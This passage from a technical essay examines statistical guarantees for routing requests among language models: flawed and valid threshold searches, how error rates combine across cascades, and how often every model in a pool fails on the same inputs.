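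If the true violation rate is 50%, all 32 patterns of safe and unsafe questions are equally likely. In 8 of them, the top two questions are both safe, so the set of two passes. In 2 more, exactly one of the top two is unsafe and the bottom three are all safe, so only the set of five passes. At least one threshold therefore passes in 10 of the 32 patterns, a probability of 0.3125, which exceeds the promised maximum of 0.25.

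At exactly 50%, the approved threshold would just meet the limit. But if the true rate is 51%, every threshold breaks the limit, and the algorithm still approves one with probability 0.299. That probability stays above 0.25 until the true rate is almost 55%. A strictest-first search that starts with the set of two must pass on that set before continuing. It passes with probability 0.25 at a true rate of 50% and 0.24 at 51%.

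More calibration data can make the problem worse because it adds thresholds. When the true rate is exactly α at every threshold, the chance that at least one passes approaches 1 as the calibration set grows, since a long enough run of random outcomes eventually strays far below its average. But a threshold whose true rate is far above α is still unlikely to pass on a large sample, so the false approvals mostly involve thresholds whose rates are only slightly above α.

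In the version on language models, Uddin and Bauer instead defend the search by reporting that the violation rate fell or stayed level as the threshold rose in 99.3% of steps on GSM8K and 99.8% on MMLU, up to the chosen threshold. They describe this as consistent with the monotonicity condition in conformal risk control. That condition applies to the loss on each example and leads to a limit on average loss, whereas the router's guarantee is a high-probability limit on a rate among accepted questions. More importantly, the search fails to meet that guarantee in the example above even though monotonicity holds perfectly there, since the true violation rate is constant and so never rises with the threshold.

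Monotonicity does help with the strictest-first search. Bates and colleagues proved that if the true risk never rises as the rule becomes more cautious, a bound that is valid for each setting separately is enough. Their method picks the least cautious setting for which that setting *and every more cautious one* pass. Uddin and Bauer's rule doesn't require the more cautious settings to pass.

We can't tell from the experiments whether the flaw mattered in practice. Uddin and colleagues tested the method on 35 datasets with six definitions of "safe", using simpler models than chatbots. At α = 0.10, the method found a threshold in 34 of 210 cases, and the violation rate on test data exceeded the limit in 7 of those 34 (21%). At α = 0.05, it exceeded the limit in 36% of the cases with a threshold. Both percentages are higher than δ, which was 0.10, but they leave out the cases where the method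 routed nothing, which the guarantee counts as successes. Uddin and colleagues attribute the violations to small samples and borderline cases. The test samples were also small enough that the violation rate for an acceptable threshold could exceed the limit by chance.

### Searches that keep the guarantee

The simplest valid search uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of rules tested, as a designer can divide it among regions. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, tests five methods with 21 thresholds each and three sizes of calibration set, for a total of 315 rules. Each test may therefore fail with a probability of 0.05 ÷ 315, or about 0.016%. The designer can then choose whichever passing rule has the highest coverage, because all 315 bounds hold at once with 95% probability. *ShiftGuard* fixes the thresholds before using any calibration label, because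 choosing them after seeing the results would involve further tests that the correction doesn't count.

As with regions, the stricter level adds fairly little to the number of examples each test needs. The main setting in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) has 23 rules, δ = 0.05 and a 1.5% error limit. Certifying one of those rules takes at least 406 accepted answers, all of them correct, compared with 199 if there were only one rule.

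The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same examples, because their errors are nearly the same too. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) instead simulates how the estimates at different thresholds vary together, which can give much tighter bounds when risk changes smoothly with the threshold.

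Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of tests with a binary search. They test the middle threshold, move to a looser one if it passes or a stricter one if it fails, and repeat. With 5,000 examples, this takes 13 steps, so they divide δ by 13. On small photographs in ten classes, with a 2% error limit and δ = 0.001, the model answered 84.7% of test images and got 1.49% of those wrong. With a 1% limit, it answered 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong.

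Their proof treats the 13 thresholds as fixed, although each one depends on the earlier results. Dividing by 13 is still enough if true risk never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. In that case, if a good threshold fails by bad luck, the search moves to stricter ones, which are all good and so can't be falsely approved. The first false approval can therefore happen only on the path the search would follow if every test gave the right answer, and that path is fixed in advance. If true risk can rise as the threshold becomes stricter, it is safer to correct for every threshold the search could have reached.

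Testing thresholds from strictest to loosest doesn't require dividing δ among them, but it can stop too early. In the five-question example, a search that began with the top question would fail immediately, because one example is never enough to pass the test. Kotte therefore considers only thresholds that accept at least 20 examples, and Angelopoulos and colleagues require 25 in their test on image classification. An unlucky failure near the start also ends the search, however good the looser thresholds are. *I-CALM* (2026) reduces this risk by starting from several points fixed in advance and dividing δ among them.

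*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes another option, which is to choose a threshold on one set of examples and test it on another, without correcting for the search. The designer can search the first set in any way, including with Uddin and Bauer's algorithm, but has to label both sets and can test only one threshold on the second.

The table compares these searches for a 2% error limit and δ = 0.05. The last column gives the minimum number of accepted answers a threshold needs to pass when all of them are correct.

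| Search | Level of each test | Error-free answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fixed thresholds, Bonferroni | 0.05% | 377 |
| Binary search over 5,000 examples | 0.38% | 276 |
| Strictest first, five starting points | 1% | 228 |
| Strictest first, one starting point | 5% | 149 |
| Threshold chosen on separate data | 5% | 149, plus the data for choosing |

For a single score that ranks inputs reasonably well, strictest-first testing is usually the best choice, because it uses all of δ at each step and needs no second set of labels. Uddin and Bauer could adopt it without changing their gate, labels or bound. Their threshold would stay the same or become stricter, so on the same data Mixtral would receive at most 36.7% of the GSM8K questions and 90.3% of the MMLU questions.

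## Combining guarantees across several models

The guarantees described so far cover one model or one router. Whether several of them add up to a guarantee for the whole system depends on a simple identity. If each request gets its answer from exactly one model, then

system error = Σ_i w_i × e_i

where w_i is the share of all requests that go to model i, and e_i is that model's error rate *on the requests it receives*. In the running example with perfect routing, A gets 60% of requests and errs on 2% of them, while B gets 40% and errs on 10%. The system's error rate is 1.2% + 4.0% = 5.2%, or 52 wrong answers in 1,000.

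The identity is only a count of errors, so it holds for any models and any router. The usual mistake is using the wrong figure for e_i. Suppose the router sends 10% of each kind of request to the wrong model.

| | Perfect routing: requests | Wrong | Error rate | 10% misrouted: requests | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 580 | 29.6 | 5.1% |
| Model B | 400 | 40 | 10.0% | 420 | 42 | 10.0% |
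| System | 1,000 | 52 | 5.2% | 1,000 | 71.6 | 7.2% |

A is still wrong on only 2% of routine requests, but 40 of its 580 requests are now hard ones, and it gets 47% of those wrong. The total number of correct answers falls from 948 to about 928. Even slight misrouting can make A's error rate exceed its validated figure. If A gets all 600 routine requests plus 14 hard ones, its error rate rises above 3%.

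A designer should therefore run the router on held-out requests first, then grade each model on the requests it receives rather than on clean examples of the kind it is meant to handle. The table may even be optimistic, because it assumes that A does as well on misrouted hard requests as on other hard ones. Whatever caused the router to classify a hard request as routine may also cause A to make mistakes on it.

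The models' risks add even when their mistakes are not independent. Suppose B would also fail on all 12 of the routine requests that A gets wrong under perfect routing. The system still gives 52 wrong answers, because B never answers those 12. Overlap between the models' mistakes does affect how much a better router could gain, and it matters a great deal when a system fails only if all its models fail.

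### Conditions for adding risks

The models must answer different requests. *CopRoute* (2026) and *RACER* (2026) describe systems that break this condition by sending one request to several models. *RACER* limits the chance that none of the chosen models is right. *CopRoute* has the same goal and also estimates how likely the chosen models are to fail together. Adding the models' error rates does not give the chance that all of them are wrong. A and B are wrong on 20% and 10% of all requests, which adds up to 30%, but both are wrong on between 0 and 5.2% of requests.

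Overlap also occurs when one case needs several decisions. *CRC-Router* (2026), a system for medical AI, calibrates a separate acceptance threshold for each finding to keep the expected risk of wrongly accepting a prediction within that finding's limit. If a scan involves ten findings with a 1% limit each, up to 10% of patients could have at least one wrongly accepted prediction. This sum is an upper limit rather than the exact rate, because one patient may have several errors.

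The risks must also have the same denominator to be added. Under perfect routing, A and B have selective risks of 2% and 10%, but adding these doesn't give a meaningful error rate because they are shares of different sets of requests. Their accepted-error risks, 1.2% and 4%, can be added because both are shares of all 1,000 requests.

Selective risks can be averaged instead, weighted by the number of answers from each model, and the average cannot exceed the highest of them. Keeping each model's selective risk below 5% therefore keeps the system's below 5%, but only if each model was measured on the requests it answers within the system. Suppose a cheap model accepts 600 requests and gets 24 wrong, or 4%. A strong model, tested separately on all requests, accepts 400 routine ones with 4 errors and 100 hard ones with 15, or 3.8% in total, so both models are below 5%. In a cascade, however,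 the cheap model has already answered the routine requests, so the strong model adds only the 100 hard ones. The system then gets 39 of 700 answers wrong, or 5.6%.

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, observed this failure on CommonsenseQA. When they calibrated two models' thresholds separately for the same target, the system did not reliably meet it. They then calibrated the thresholds together, using the whole system's errors and acceptances. That addresses the cause of the failure, but their rule is the one that fails in the 25-example case in the previous section. A single model is a special case of their two-model system, so their proof of a guarantee for the system does not hold either. Choosing the two thresholds on one set of examples and testing the pair on another would avoid the problem.

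Their experiment also shows how adding a second model can look more useful than it is. At a 5% limit, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters could answer 20.3% of questions alone, and adding Llama 3.1 8B raised this to 33.9%. But Llama could answer 33.4% alone, so using both models added only 0.5 percentage points over using Llama.

Every model's threshold has to be fixed before certification. Suppose a designer certifies that B adds at most 5 percentage points to the system's error, and then makes A's threshold so strict that A answers only half of the routine requests. B now receives 700 requests and adds 7 points, although its own error rate is still 10%. Searching over thresholds also requires more data as the number of models grows. Three models with 20 possible thresholds each give 8,000 combinations. With a Bonferroni correction, a 2% error limit and 95% confidence, certifying a combination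 takes at least 594 accepted answers, all correct, compared with 149 for a single combination chosen on separate data.

When several models have high-probability certificates, the designer must divide the allowed chance of failure among them, as with certificates for several regions. If three models split a 5% chance equally, certifying a 1% error limit takes 408 error-free examples per model instead of 299. The combined guarantee holds even if the certificates tend to fail together. Guarantees on average risk, such as conformal risk control, have no such chance of failure to divide, so the designer divides the error limit instead.

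Combining several checks can also reduce coverage. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) describes a model that answers only if two gates both accept the input. If each gate accepts 85% of inputs, the model could answer as few as 70%, because the two gates may reject entirely different inputs.

Finally, the sum has to include errors from the fallback, whether it is a model or a person. If a cascade accepts 80% of requests with an accepted-error risk of 2% of all requests, and the fallback answers the other 20% and gets 30% of them wrong, users receive wrong answers to 8% of requests. Three quarters of those errors come from the fallback, and a guarantee on accepted answers doesn't cover the fallback.

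### Certifying a cascade stage by stage

Sun and colleagues' Compositional Conformal Risk Control combines most of these conditions in one procedure. It gives each stage k of a cascade a budget α_k, which limits the stage's risk of accepting an error, measured over all requests. The budgets add up to the system's limit α.

The procedure has four steps:

1. On one set of examples, build several candidate cascades, each with its own budgets and thresholds, and then freeze them.
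2. On a second set, pick the candidate with the lowest cost per unit of accuracy.
3. For each stage, run the whole frozen cascade on a fresh set of n examples and count the m wrong answers that this stage accepts. The stage passes if (m + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α_k.
4. Use the cascade only if every stage passes. Otherwise, switch to a policy chosen in advance.

The proof treats the n test examples and the future request as n + 1 interchangeable requests. With n = 99 and a stage budget of 2%, the stage passes if it makes at most one error on the test examples. Suppose it would accept wrong answers to exactly two of the 100 requests. It then passes only if the future request is one of those two, because otherwise both errors are among the test examples. The chance that the stage passes *and* then errs on the future request is therefore 2 in 100. With one bad request the chance is 1 in 100, and with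 three or more it is zero because the stage always fails, so the chance never exceeds 2%.

The cascade runs only if every stage passes, so the chance that it runs and stage k accepts a wrong answer is at most α_k. These chances add up to at most α for the whole cascade. This argument does not require the stages to be independent, and it would also allow all stages to share one certification set. Each stage would then have more examples than in the separate sets of 318 to 384 that Sun and colleagues used.

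They tested a cascade of three models on 300 questions each from MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. The table gives percentages.

| | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, small model alone (Llama 3.2 3B) | 25.3 | 45.3 | 58.3 |
| Wrong answers, middle model alone (GLM-4 9B) | 15.0 | 13.3 | 30.7 |
| Wrong answers, large model alone (Qwen3 14B) | 11.7 | 8.3 | 25.0 |
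| Wrong answers, certified cascade | 16.7 | 24.7 | 35.0 |
| Budget in the main results | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Smallest budget that passed | 35 | 30 | 40 |

All three stages passed on all three benchmarks at a budget of 45%. The cascade also answered two to six more questions correctly out of 300 than a cascade certified with a single check on the whole system. On HellaSwag, it cost 30% less.

### How much the certificate is worth

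A limit of 45% is too loose to be useful, since the weakest model could answer every MMLU question and get only 25.3% wrong. The middle model alone was more accurate than the cascade on all three benchmarks, and cheaper. On GSM8K, it made about half as many errors and cost about 5% less. The experiment shows that the procedure can be carried out, but gives no reason to use this cascade.

The tighter budgets do not change this. On every benchmark, the smallest budget that passed was well above the middle model's error rate on the test questions. Sun and colleagues also chose 45% as a budget at which both their method and the single check passed on every benchmark, and state that the guarantee does not cover a budget chosen by looking at certification results.

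Part of the difficulty comes from dividing the budget in advance. On GSM8K with a 25% budget, the three stages' statistics added up to only 18.2%, but the cascade failed because the last stage accepted 11 wrong answers in 384 when its share of the budget allowed 10. The division does show a designer which stage to fix. On MMLU with a 30% budget, the first two stages used about 2 and 2.5 times their shares, while the third used only 14% of its own.

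The MMLU results also raise doubts about exchangeability. The cascade's accepted-error risk was estimated at about 40% from the certification examples, but it was 16.7% on the test questions. Chance alone would hardly ever produce so large a difference, so the test questions were probably easier. If they had been that much harder instead, the certificate would have been badly misleading. On GSM8K and HellaSwag, the two figures were close.

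The accounting also treats the fallback's answers as zero risk, even when they are wrong. This hardly affected the certified cascade, which used the fallback for three questions on GSM8K and none on the other benchmarks. The figures imply that all three answers were wrong. The effect was larger in an uncertified variant with stricter routing. On MMLU, that variant had the lowest measured risk of any method, at 9.3%, because the measure excluded errors from the fallback. With those errors included, 13.3% of the answers it delivered were wrong, compared with 11.7% for the large model alone.

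The guarantee also averages over occasions when certification fails and the cascade never runs, which count as zero risk. If the cascade passes with probability P, its risk *given that it runs* may be as high as α ÷ P. In the earlier one-stage example, with 99 examples and a 2% limit, a stage with a true risk of 4% still passes about 9% of the time. Its risk averaged over all certification attempts is 0.09 × 4% = 0.36%, well within the limit, but users of a cascade that passed face a risk of 4%.

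A high-probability certificate would limit the chance of approving such a cascade, but it needs more data. With a 2% limit and 95% confidence, 99 examples are too few even if the cascade makes no errors.

### Other guarantees for the whole system

*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) decides whether to accept an answer by using a set of plausible answers instead of a confidence threshold. Each stage samples 16 answers and scores each option by the share of samples that gave a different answer. Options that score below a calibrated cut-off stay in the set. If option A gets 10 samples, B gets 4, and C and D get 1 each, A scores 0.375 and B scores 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5, only A remains and the cascade accepts it. With a cut-off of 0.8, B stays too and the question goes to the next model.

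Calibration ensures that each stage's set misses the right answer on at most a fraction α of all questions. An accepted answer can be wrong only if that stage's set missed the right one, and each question can be accepted at only one stage. The risk of accepting a wrong answer across K stages is therefore at most Kα. To keep that risk to 5% with two stages, a designer would set α to 2.5%.

Dou and colleagues also give a tighter limit of α, under the extra assumption that the set misses the right answer on at most a share α of the questions that end at each stage. Conformal prediction does not ensure this. With α = 10% and 1,000 questions, a stage may miss the right answer on 100. If it accepts 200 questions and all 100 misses are among them, half of its accepted answers are wrong.

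They tested two-stage cascades from four model families on 18 benchmarks. With α at 10%, the final set missed the right answer on at most 13.8% of questions, so every result was within the 20% limit. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the Llama cascade's miss rate was 13.0%, too far above 10% to be explained by the choice of test questions. This is fairly good evidence that the extra assumption fails at least sometimes, so designers should rely on Kα.

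The low miss rates elsewhere are weaker evidence than they seem that people receive correct answers. In 22 of the 72 combinations of model family and benchmark, the measured miss rate was zero. This can happen if the right answer is absent from all 16 samples on more than a tenth of the calibration questions. The cut-off then rises to its maximum and every option enters the set, so the set always contains the right answer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, the Llama cascade had a miss rate of zero but answered about 44% of questions incorrectly. Those answers came from the fallback, which picks the most frequent answer in the last set and has no guarantee.

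The sampling is also expensive. Sun and colleagues ran a three-stage version on their 300 MMLU questions. It got 85.0% right but cost nearly 18 times as much as their own cascade, which got 83.3% right. A single run of the middle model also got 85.0% right.

*Conformal Risk-Controlled Routing* (Xue and colleagues, 2025) limits a different quantity, calibrating one loss for a system with a small model and several larger ones. *CR^2* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a phone that either runs a small model itself or sends the request to larger ones on a nearby server. The phone must decide before it has any estimate of how well the server's models would do. *CR^2* counts it as an error when the phone keeps a request that a better-informed reference router would have sent on, and uses conformal risk control to limit the share of all requests with such errors.

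This guarantee limits disagreement between two routers, not wrong answers. The reference router scores each model by its estimated chance of being right minus a penalty for cost and delay. Suppose the phone's model has a 50% chance of being right and a penalty of 0.05, while the best server model has a 90% chance and a penalty of 0.50. The scores are 0.45 and 0.40, so the reference router would keep the request on the phone. A wrong answer from either model does not count as an error under the guarantee. At the same accuracy, the system cost up to 16.9% less than other routers, so it may be a good way to save battery and time, but its guarantee cannot replace one on accuracy.

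### What assurance cases add

None of these calculations shows that the certified cascade is the one running, or that its inputs still resemble the test examples. Engineers in aviation and other safety-critical fields address such questions with an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a version that software can check. Each claim records the property, how it was measured, the result, the conditions under which it holds, and evidence tied to a digital fingerprint of the exact model or dataset. A deployment system can block a release if a required claim is missing or a result is too low.

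For a router, such a record could include each model's version, the thresholds, the budgets and the source of the calibration requests. If someone updates A or loosens its threshold, the fingerprint or the conditions no longer match, and the system can require a new test of B's contribution as well as A's.

Zhao also proposes rules for deriving claims about a whole system from claims about its parts. One rule covers properties that change form between the part and the whole. A dataset may contain no personal information at all, but a privacy claim about a model trained on data has to be a measured probability, such as how likely the model is to resist attempts to find out what was in its training set. For parallel parts, such as two models that vote together, Zhao suggests using the lower score as a cautious estimate, so a pair that scores 0.8 and 0.6 for robustness would get 0.6.

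Using the lowest of the models' accuracies as the system's guarantee is not always cautious. A majority vote among three models that are each wrong on 10 of 100 questions can be wrong on 15, if each mistake is shared by exactly two models. The rule can also fail for routers. Models A and B might be validated at 98% and 90% accuracy on the requests meant for them, which makes the minimum 90%. The system's accuracy still falls below 90% if the router misroutes more than about a quarter of each kind of request. An assurance case can record the evidence, but the rule for combining it still has to match how the system divides its requests.

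## When all the models fail on the same inputs

If every model in the pool would get a request wrong, it makes no difference which one answers. The share of such requests, called the co-failure rate β, therefore limits how well any routing method can perform.

### The ceiling

A router, a cascade and a majority vote all return an answer that some member of the pool gave. Where every member is wrong, that answer is wrong too, so

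accuracy ≤ 1 − β

The oracle router reaches this ceiling. As Chen points out, the most such a system can gain over the best single model is therefore that model's error rate minus β. In the running example, this maximum gain is between 4.8 and 10 percentage points, depending on how often A and B fail together.

Merging the models' answers can produce a right answer even when every model is wrong, which routing cannot do. Suppose two models choose among three options, and the third is right. One model gives the options probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, and the other gives 10%, 50% and 40%. Each model alone picks a wrong option, but the averages are 30%, 30% and 40%, so the merged answer is right. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) found that such corrections make a negligible difference in practice.

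### Why correlation does not reveal co-failure

Designers often judge a pool of models by how strongly each pair's errors correlate. These correlations and the models' error rates determine β for a pool of two models, but not for a pool of three or more.

Suppose three models answer eight yes-or-no questions, which stand for all possible inputs. Each model is wrong on four questions, and any two are both wrong on two, as expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero. At least three patterns of errors fit this description:

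| When the third model is wrong | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | β | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When exactly one of the others is | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 25% right |
| Regardless of the others | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 50% right |
| When both or neither of the others are | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1/4 | 75% right |

Chen uses the first and last patterns to prove that pairwise correlations alone can't determine β. They do give an upper limit on β, since all three models can't fail together more often than any two of them do. The majority vote does worst where the ceiling is highest. When β is zero, at least one model is right on each question, but on six of the eight the other two outvote it.

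Correlations are a poor guide when some questions defeat every model. Suppose 5% of questions do so, and on the rest each model errs independently 20% of the time. With m models,

β = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^m

β is 8.8% for two models, 5.8% for three and 5.0% for ten, and adding more models of the same kind can't bring it below 5%. A common statistical model, the Gaussian copula, would instead predict that β approaches zero as the pool grows, even when fitted to the same pairwise correlations. It gives each AI model a hidden score on each question, assumes that the scores follow correlated bell curves, and counts a low score as an error.

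### Measuring co-failure in 67 models

Chen measured β in a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. The main test was MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems without answer options. All 67 models answered 330 of the problems, and on 17 of these every model was wrong, which gives a β of 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to the average correlation predicted 2.1%, and one fitted to every pair predicted 2.3%. In smaller pools drawn at random, the average-correlation prediction was accurate for pools of two models but fell further short as the pools grew.

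| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% | up to 3% |
| GPQA, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

Removing the answer options from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, raised β from zero to 12.7%, probably in large part because models could no longer guess. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, they would all be wrong on about one question in three million. An oracle's perfect score on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that any model knew the answers.

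The free-response figure is uncertain. A panel of five language models graded the answers by majority vote. Requiring all five to mark an answer right would raise β to 24.1%, and requiring only one would lower it to 3.8%. Only 11 models took part in both versions, and the free-response pool was smaller, which tends to raise β. On the other hand, Chen left out questions that some models failed to finish, and these tended to be harder.

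All of these estimates rest on few events. The 67-model pool also excluded dedicated reasoning models, and its best member solved only 83.6% of the MATH-500 problems, so a pool with stronger models might have a lower β. Grading can also inflate β. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) traced many apparent failures of a whole pool to biased judges, answers cut off by a length limit, and unreadable formats.

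Even a rough count of the inputs that all the models fail on can be useful before anyone trains a router. On MATH-500, the lower end of the interval for β is 3.0%, so a system that picks among these models' answers could hardly exceed 97%, or 13.4 points above the best single model's measured score. A designer can compare that possible gain with the cost of running the extra models, though a router might achieve none of it.

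### The share of the gain that routers capture

Chen's best router captured 9% of the oracle's gain, with a 95% interval from −67% to 50%. Two of the other three routers did worse than the best single model. The one that predicted each model's chance of being right lost the equivalent of 9% of the oracle's gain, and the one that predicted the best model directly lost 127%. Chen could test routers only on the 15-model pool because the records for the larger pool and for GPQA lacked the question text, so it is still unknown whether a router could capture some of the gain on those tests.

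Two larger comparisons found similar results. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Even the best versions scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, and a simple nearest-neighbour method was among the leaders. More than half of the gap came from questions that only a few models could answer. On those questions, the routers still tended to choose the models with the best average scores. Increasing the training set from 23,000 to 302,000 questions, using a larger text encoder and training it for the task added only 1.24 points on average.

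*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) distinguishes the oracle's gain from the gain of the best possible router that sees only the prompt. Suppose two models each answer every question correctly half the time, at random and independently. The oracle scores 75%, but no router that sees only the prompt can do better than 50%. With eight small open models on four benchmarks, the oracle's gain was 9.7 to 30.7 points, and the strongest prompt router captured 7.5% to 14.4% of it. Those results don't show how much a better router could learn from the prompt.

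### Choosing models that fail on different inputs

Instead of betting on one model, a system can call several and try to ensure that at least one is right. *CopRoute* does this as follows:

1. On one set of labelled questions, start with the most accurate model. Then keep adding the model that answers the most questions that all the earlier ones missed.
2. For each new request, go down this list and multiply the router's estimates of each model's chance of failure. Stop once the estimated chance that at least one model is right exceeds a cutoff.
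3. On fresh calibration questions, count those on which every called model fails, and use conformal risk control to choose the smallest cutoff that keeps such failures within the limit.

Suppose the first model gets 80 of 100 questions right. A second model gets 78 right, including only 3 of the 20 that the first missed. A third gets 50 right, including 15 of those 20. *CopRoute* picks the third model next, even though it is much less accurate than the second, because the first and third together get 95 questions right, compared with 83 for the first and second.

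If three models fail with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the stopping step multiplies these to estimate the chance that every model called so far fails, which is 0.15 after two models and 0.06 after three. With a cutoff of 0.9 for the chance that at least one succeeds, the system calls all three. Multiplying treats the failures as independent, which they rarely are, but the guarantee still holds because the calibration step counts actual joint failures. Like the certified cascade's guarantee, it averages over failed certification attempts.

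On MMLU, with eleven models and a 10% limit, *CopRoute* called an average of 3.0 models per question, compared with 5.6 for the better version of RACER, which scores each model separately. But on MBPP, a programming benchmark, all eleven models failed together on 13.4% of tasks, so no set of them, in any order, could meet a 5% or 10% limit. *CopRoute* issues no certificate in such cases.

The certificate also doesn't cover the choice of an answer from the set. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) expresses the accuracy of a system that picks one of its candidates as a product:

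final accuracy = chance that a right answer is present × chance of picking it when it is

On MMLU, *CopRoute* returned the answer from the called model with the highest router score and was right 81.0% of the time. If at least one called model gave the right answer on 90% of questions, as the limit allows, the system picked it in about 90% of those cases. Calling all eleven models and picking the same way gave 80.2% accuracy. The best single model scored 81.4% and cost less, although it couldn't meet either limit by itself.

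A majority vote is often a poor way to choose among models' answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A trained selector can do better. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), a selector choosing among seven models' answers scored 96.2%, compared with 95.3% for the best model and 88.6% for the most common answer. An oracle, which picks a correct answer whenever any model gives one, scored 99.8%, so the selector achieved a fifth of the oracle's gain over the best model. Multiple candidate answers are most useful when they can be checked reliably, for example by a proof checker.

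### How much ability goes unused

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with Chen's. They ran 21 models ten times on each question from 16 benchmarks. Choosing the model most likely to be right on each question would cut errors by 54% on average, compared with using the best single model on each benchmark. Running every model ten times and having a free, perfect judge pick the answer would cut them by 82%.

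These percentages give benchmarks with hardly any errors left as much weight as the others. On TruthfulQA, for example, a rise from 98.8% to 99.5% counts as a 57% reduction in errors. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.8% with the ideal choice of model and to 95.2% with ten tries and the judge. Measured by average accuracy, errors fell by 36% and 73%.

Chen's results show a similar amount of unused ability. On the 15-model test, the oracle would have cut errors by 57%. Perfect choice would therefore help a lot in both studies, but it is unclear how much of that benefit a real system can obtain.

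Part of the oracle's gain is luck, because a model that usually fails on a question may succeed in the one run that is scored. In Fowler and colleagues' data, running every model once and having a perfect judge pick the best answer would give 91.7% accuracy. A router that knew each model's true chance of success but had to choose in advance would get 88.8%. About a third of the oracle's 9.3-point gain over the best single models therefore comes from successes that no router could predict. Lu and colleagues found a smaller effect on their benchmark, where about 93% of the gap between the best router and the oracle remained after they judged each model by the majority of ten runs.

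The rest of the gain reflects lasting differences between models, but the routers tested so far have learned little about these from the question alone. A judge that sees the answers can do better than these routers. Ten of the 16 benchmarks test programming, where a system can run the code and reject what fails. The 82% figure is most realistic there, although real tests miss some bugs and ten tries from every model cost about 55 times as much as one run of the best model. Answers to legal and medical questions can seldom be checked this way. Fowler and colleagues state that their frontier is not a deployment strategy.

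### Regions that no model covers

Even with ten tries from 21 models and a perfect judge, 22.5% of the tasks in BigCodeBench, a programming test, remained unsolved. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a "blind-spot floor" for cases where a model has no chance of proposing a useful step. Neither more samples nor a better judge can lower that floor.

A system with a fixed error limit has to abstain on some of these inputs or pass them to a person. Suppose all the models fail on 12.7% of inputs (β = 12.7%), as in the free-response science test, and the selective risk must stay within 2%. Even an oracle router would be wrong on those inputs, so by Kotte's bound it would have to withhold at least (0.127 − 0.02) ÷ (1 − 0.02) = 10.9% of its answers. A real router would have to withhold more, because it also makes mistakes where some model is right.

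Checking whether the models agree won't reliably identify inputs on which they all fail. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated direct relationship, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A cascade that accepts an answer when its models agree would accept these mistakes. To find regions that no model covers, a designer needs to test the models on labelled examples from each region and count those that every model gets wrong.

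Adding a model lowers β only if the new model succeeds where all the others fail, which a similar model will rarely do. A human reviewer may bring different knowledge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. But pairwise correlations can't show whether people succeed where all the models fail, so a designer has to test the reviewers on the inputs that every model got wrong. If the reviewers fail on those inputs too, the system should give no answer.

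## Changing models in the middle of a task

The guarantees in the previous sections assume that how one request is handled does not affect the next. This assumption fails for an AI *agent*, a model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps. When an agent edits a file or runs a command, it changes what the next step starts from. If the router gives that step to another model, the new model has to continue from a situation it might never have reached by itself.

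The identity for adding up error rates still holds, but each model's error rate now depends on which models acted before it. Suppose A and B each complete 95% of tasks when working alone. Those figures don't guarantee any minimum success rate for a system that switches from A to B halfway, because nobody has tested B on A's half-finished work.

### Two stable controllers that fail together

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, has a simple example of this problem. Describe a machine's state by two numbers, x and y, with (0, 0) as the goal. At each step, one controller turns (x, y) into (2y, 0), and another turns it into (0, 2x). As matrices, they are

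P = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and Q = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

Multiplying either matrix by itself gives zero, so each controller alone reaches the goal from any state within two steps. But QP = [[0, 0], [0, 4]], so running P and then Q multiplies y by four.

| Step | P alone | Q alone | P and Q in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) |
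| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (8, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 16) |

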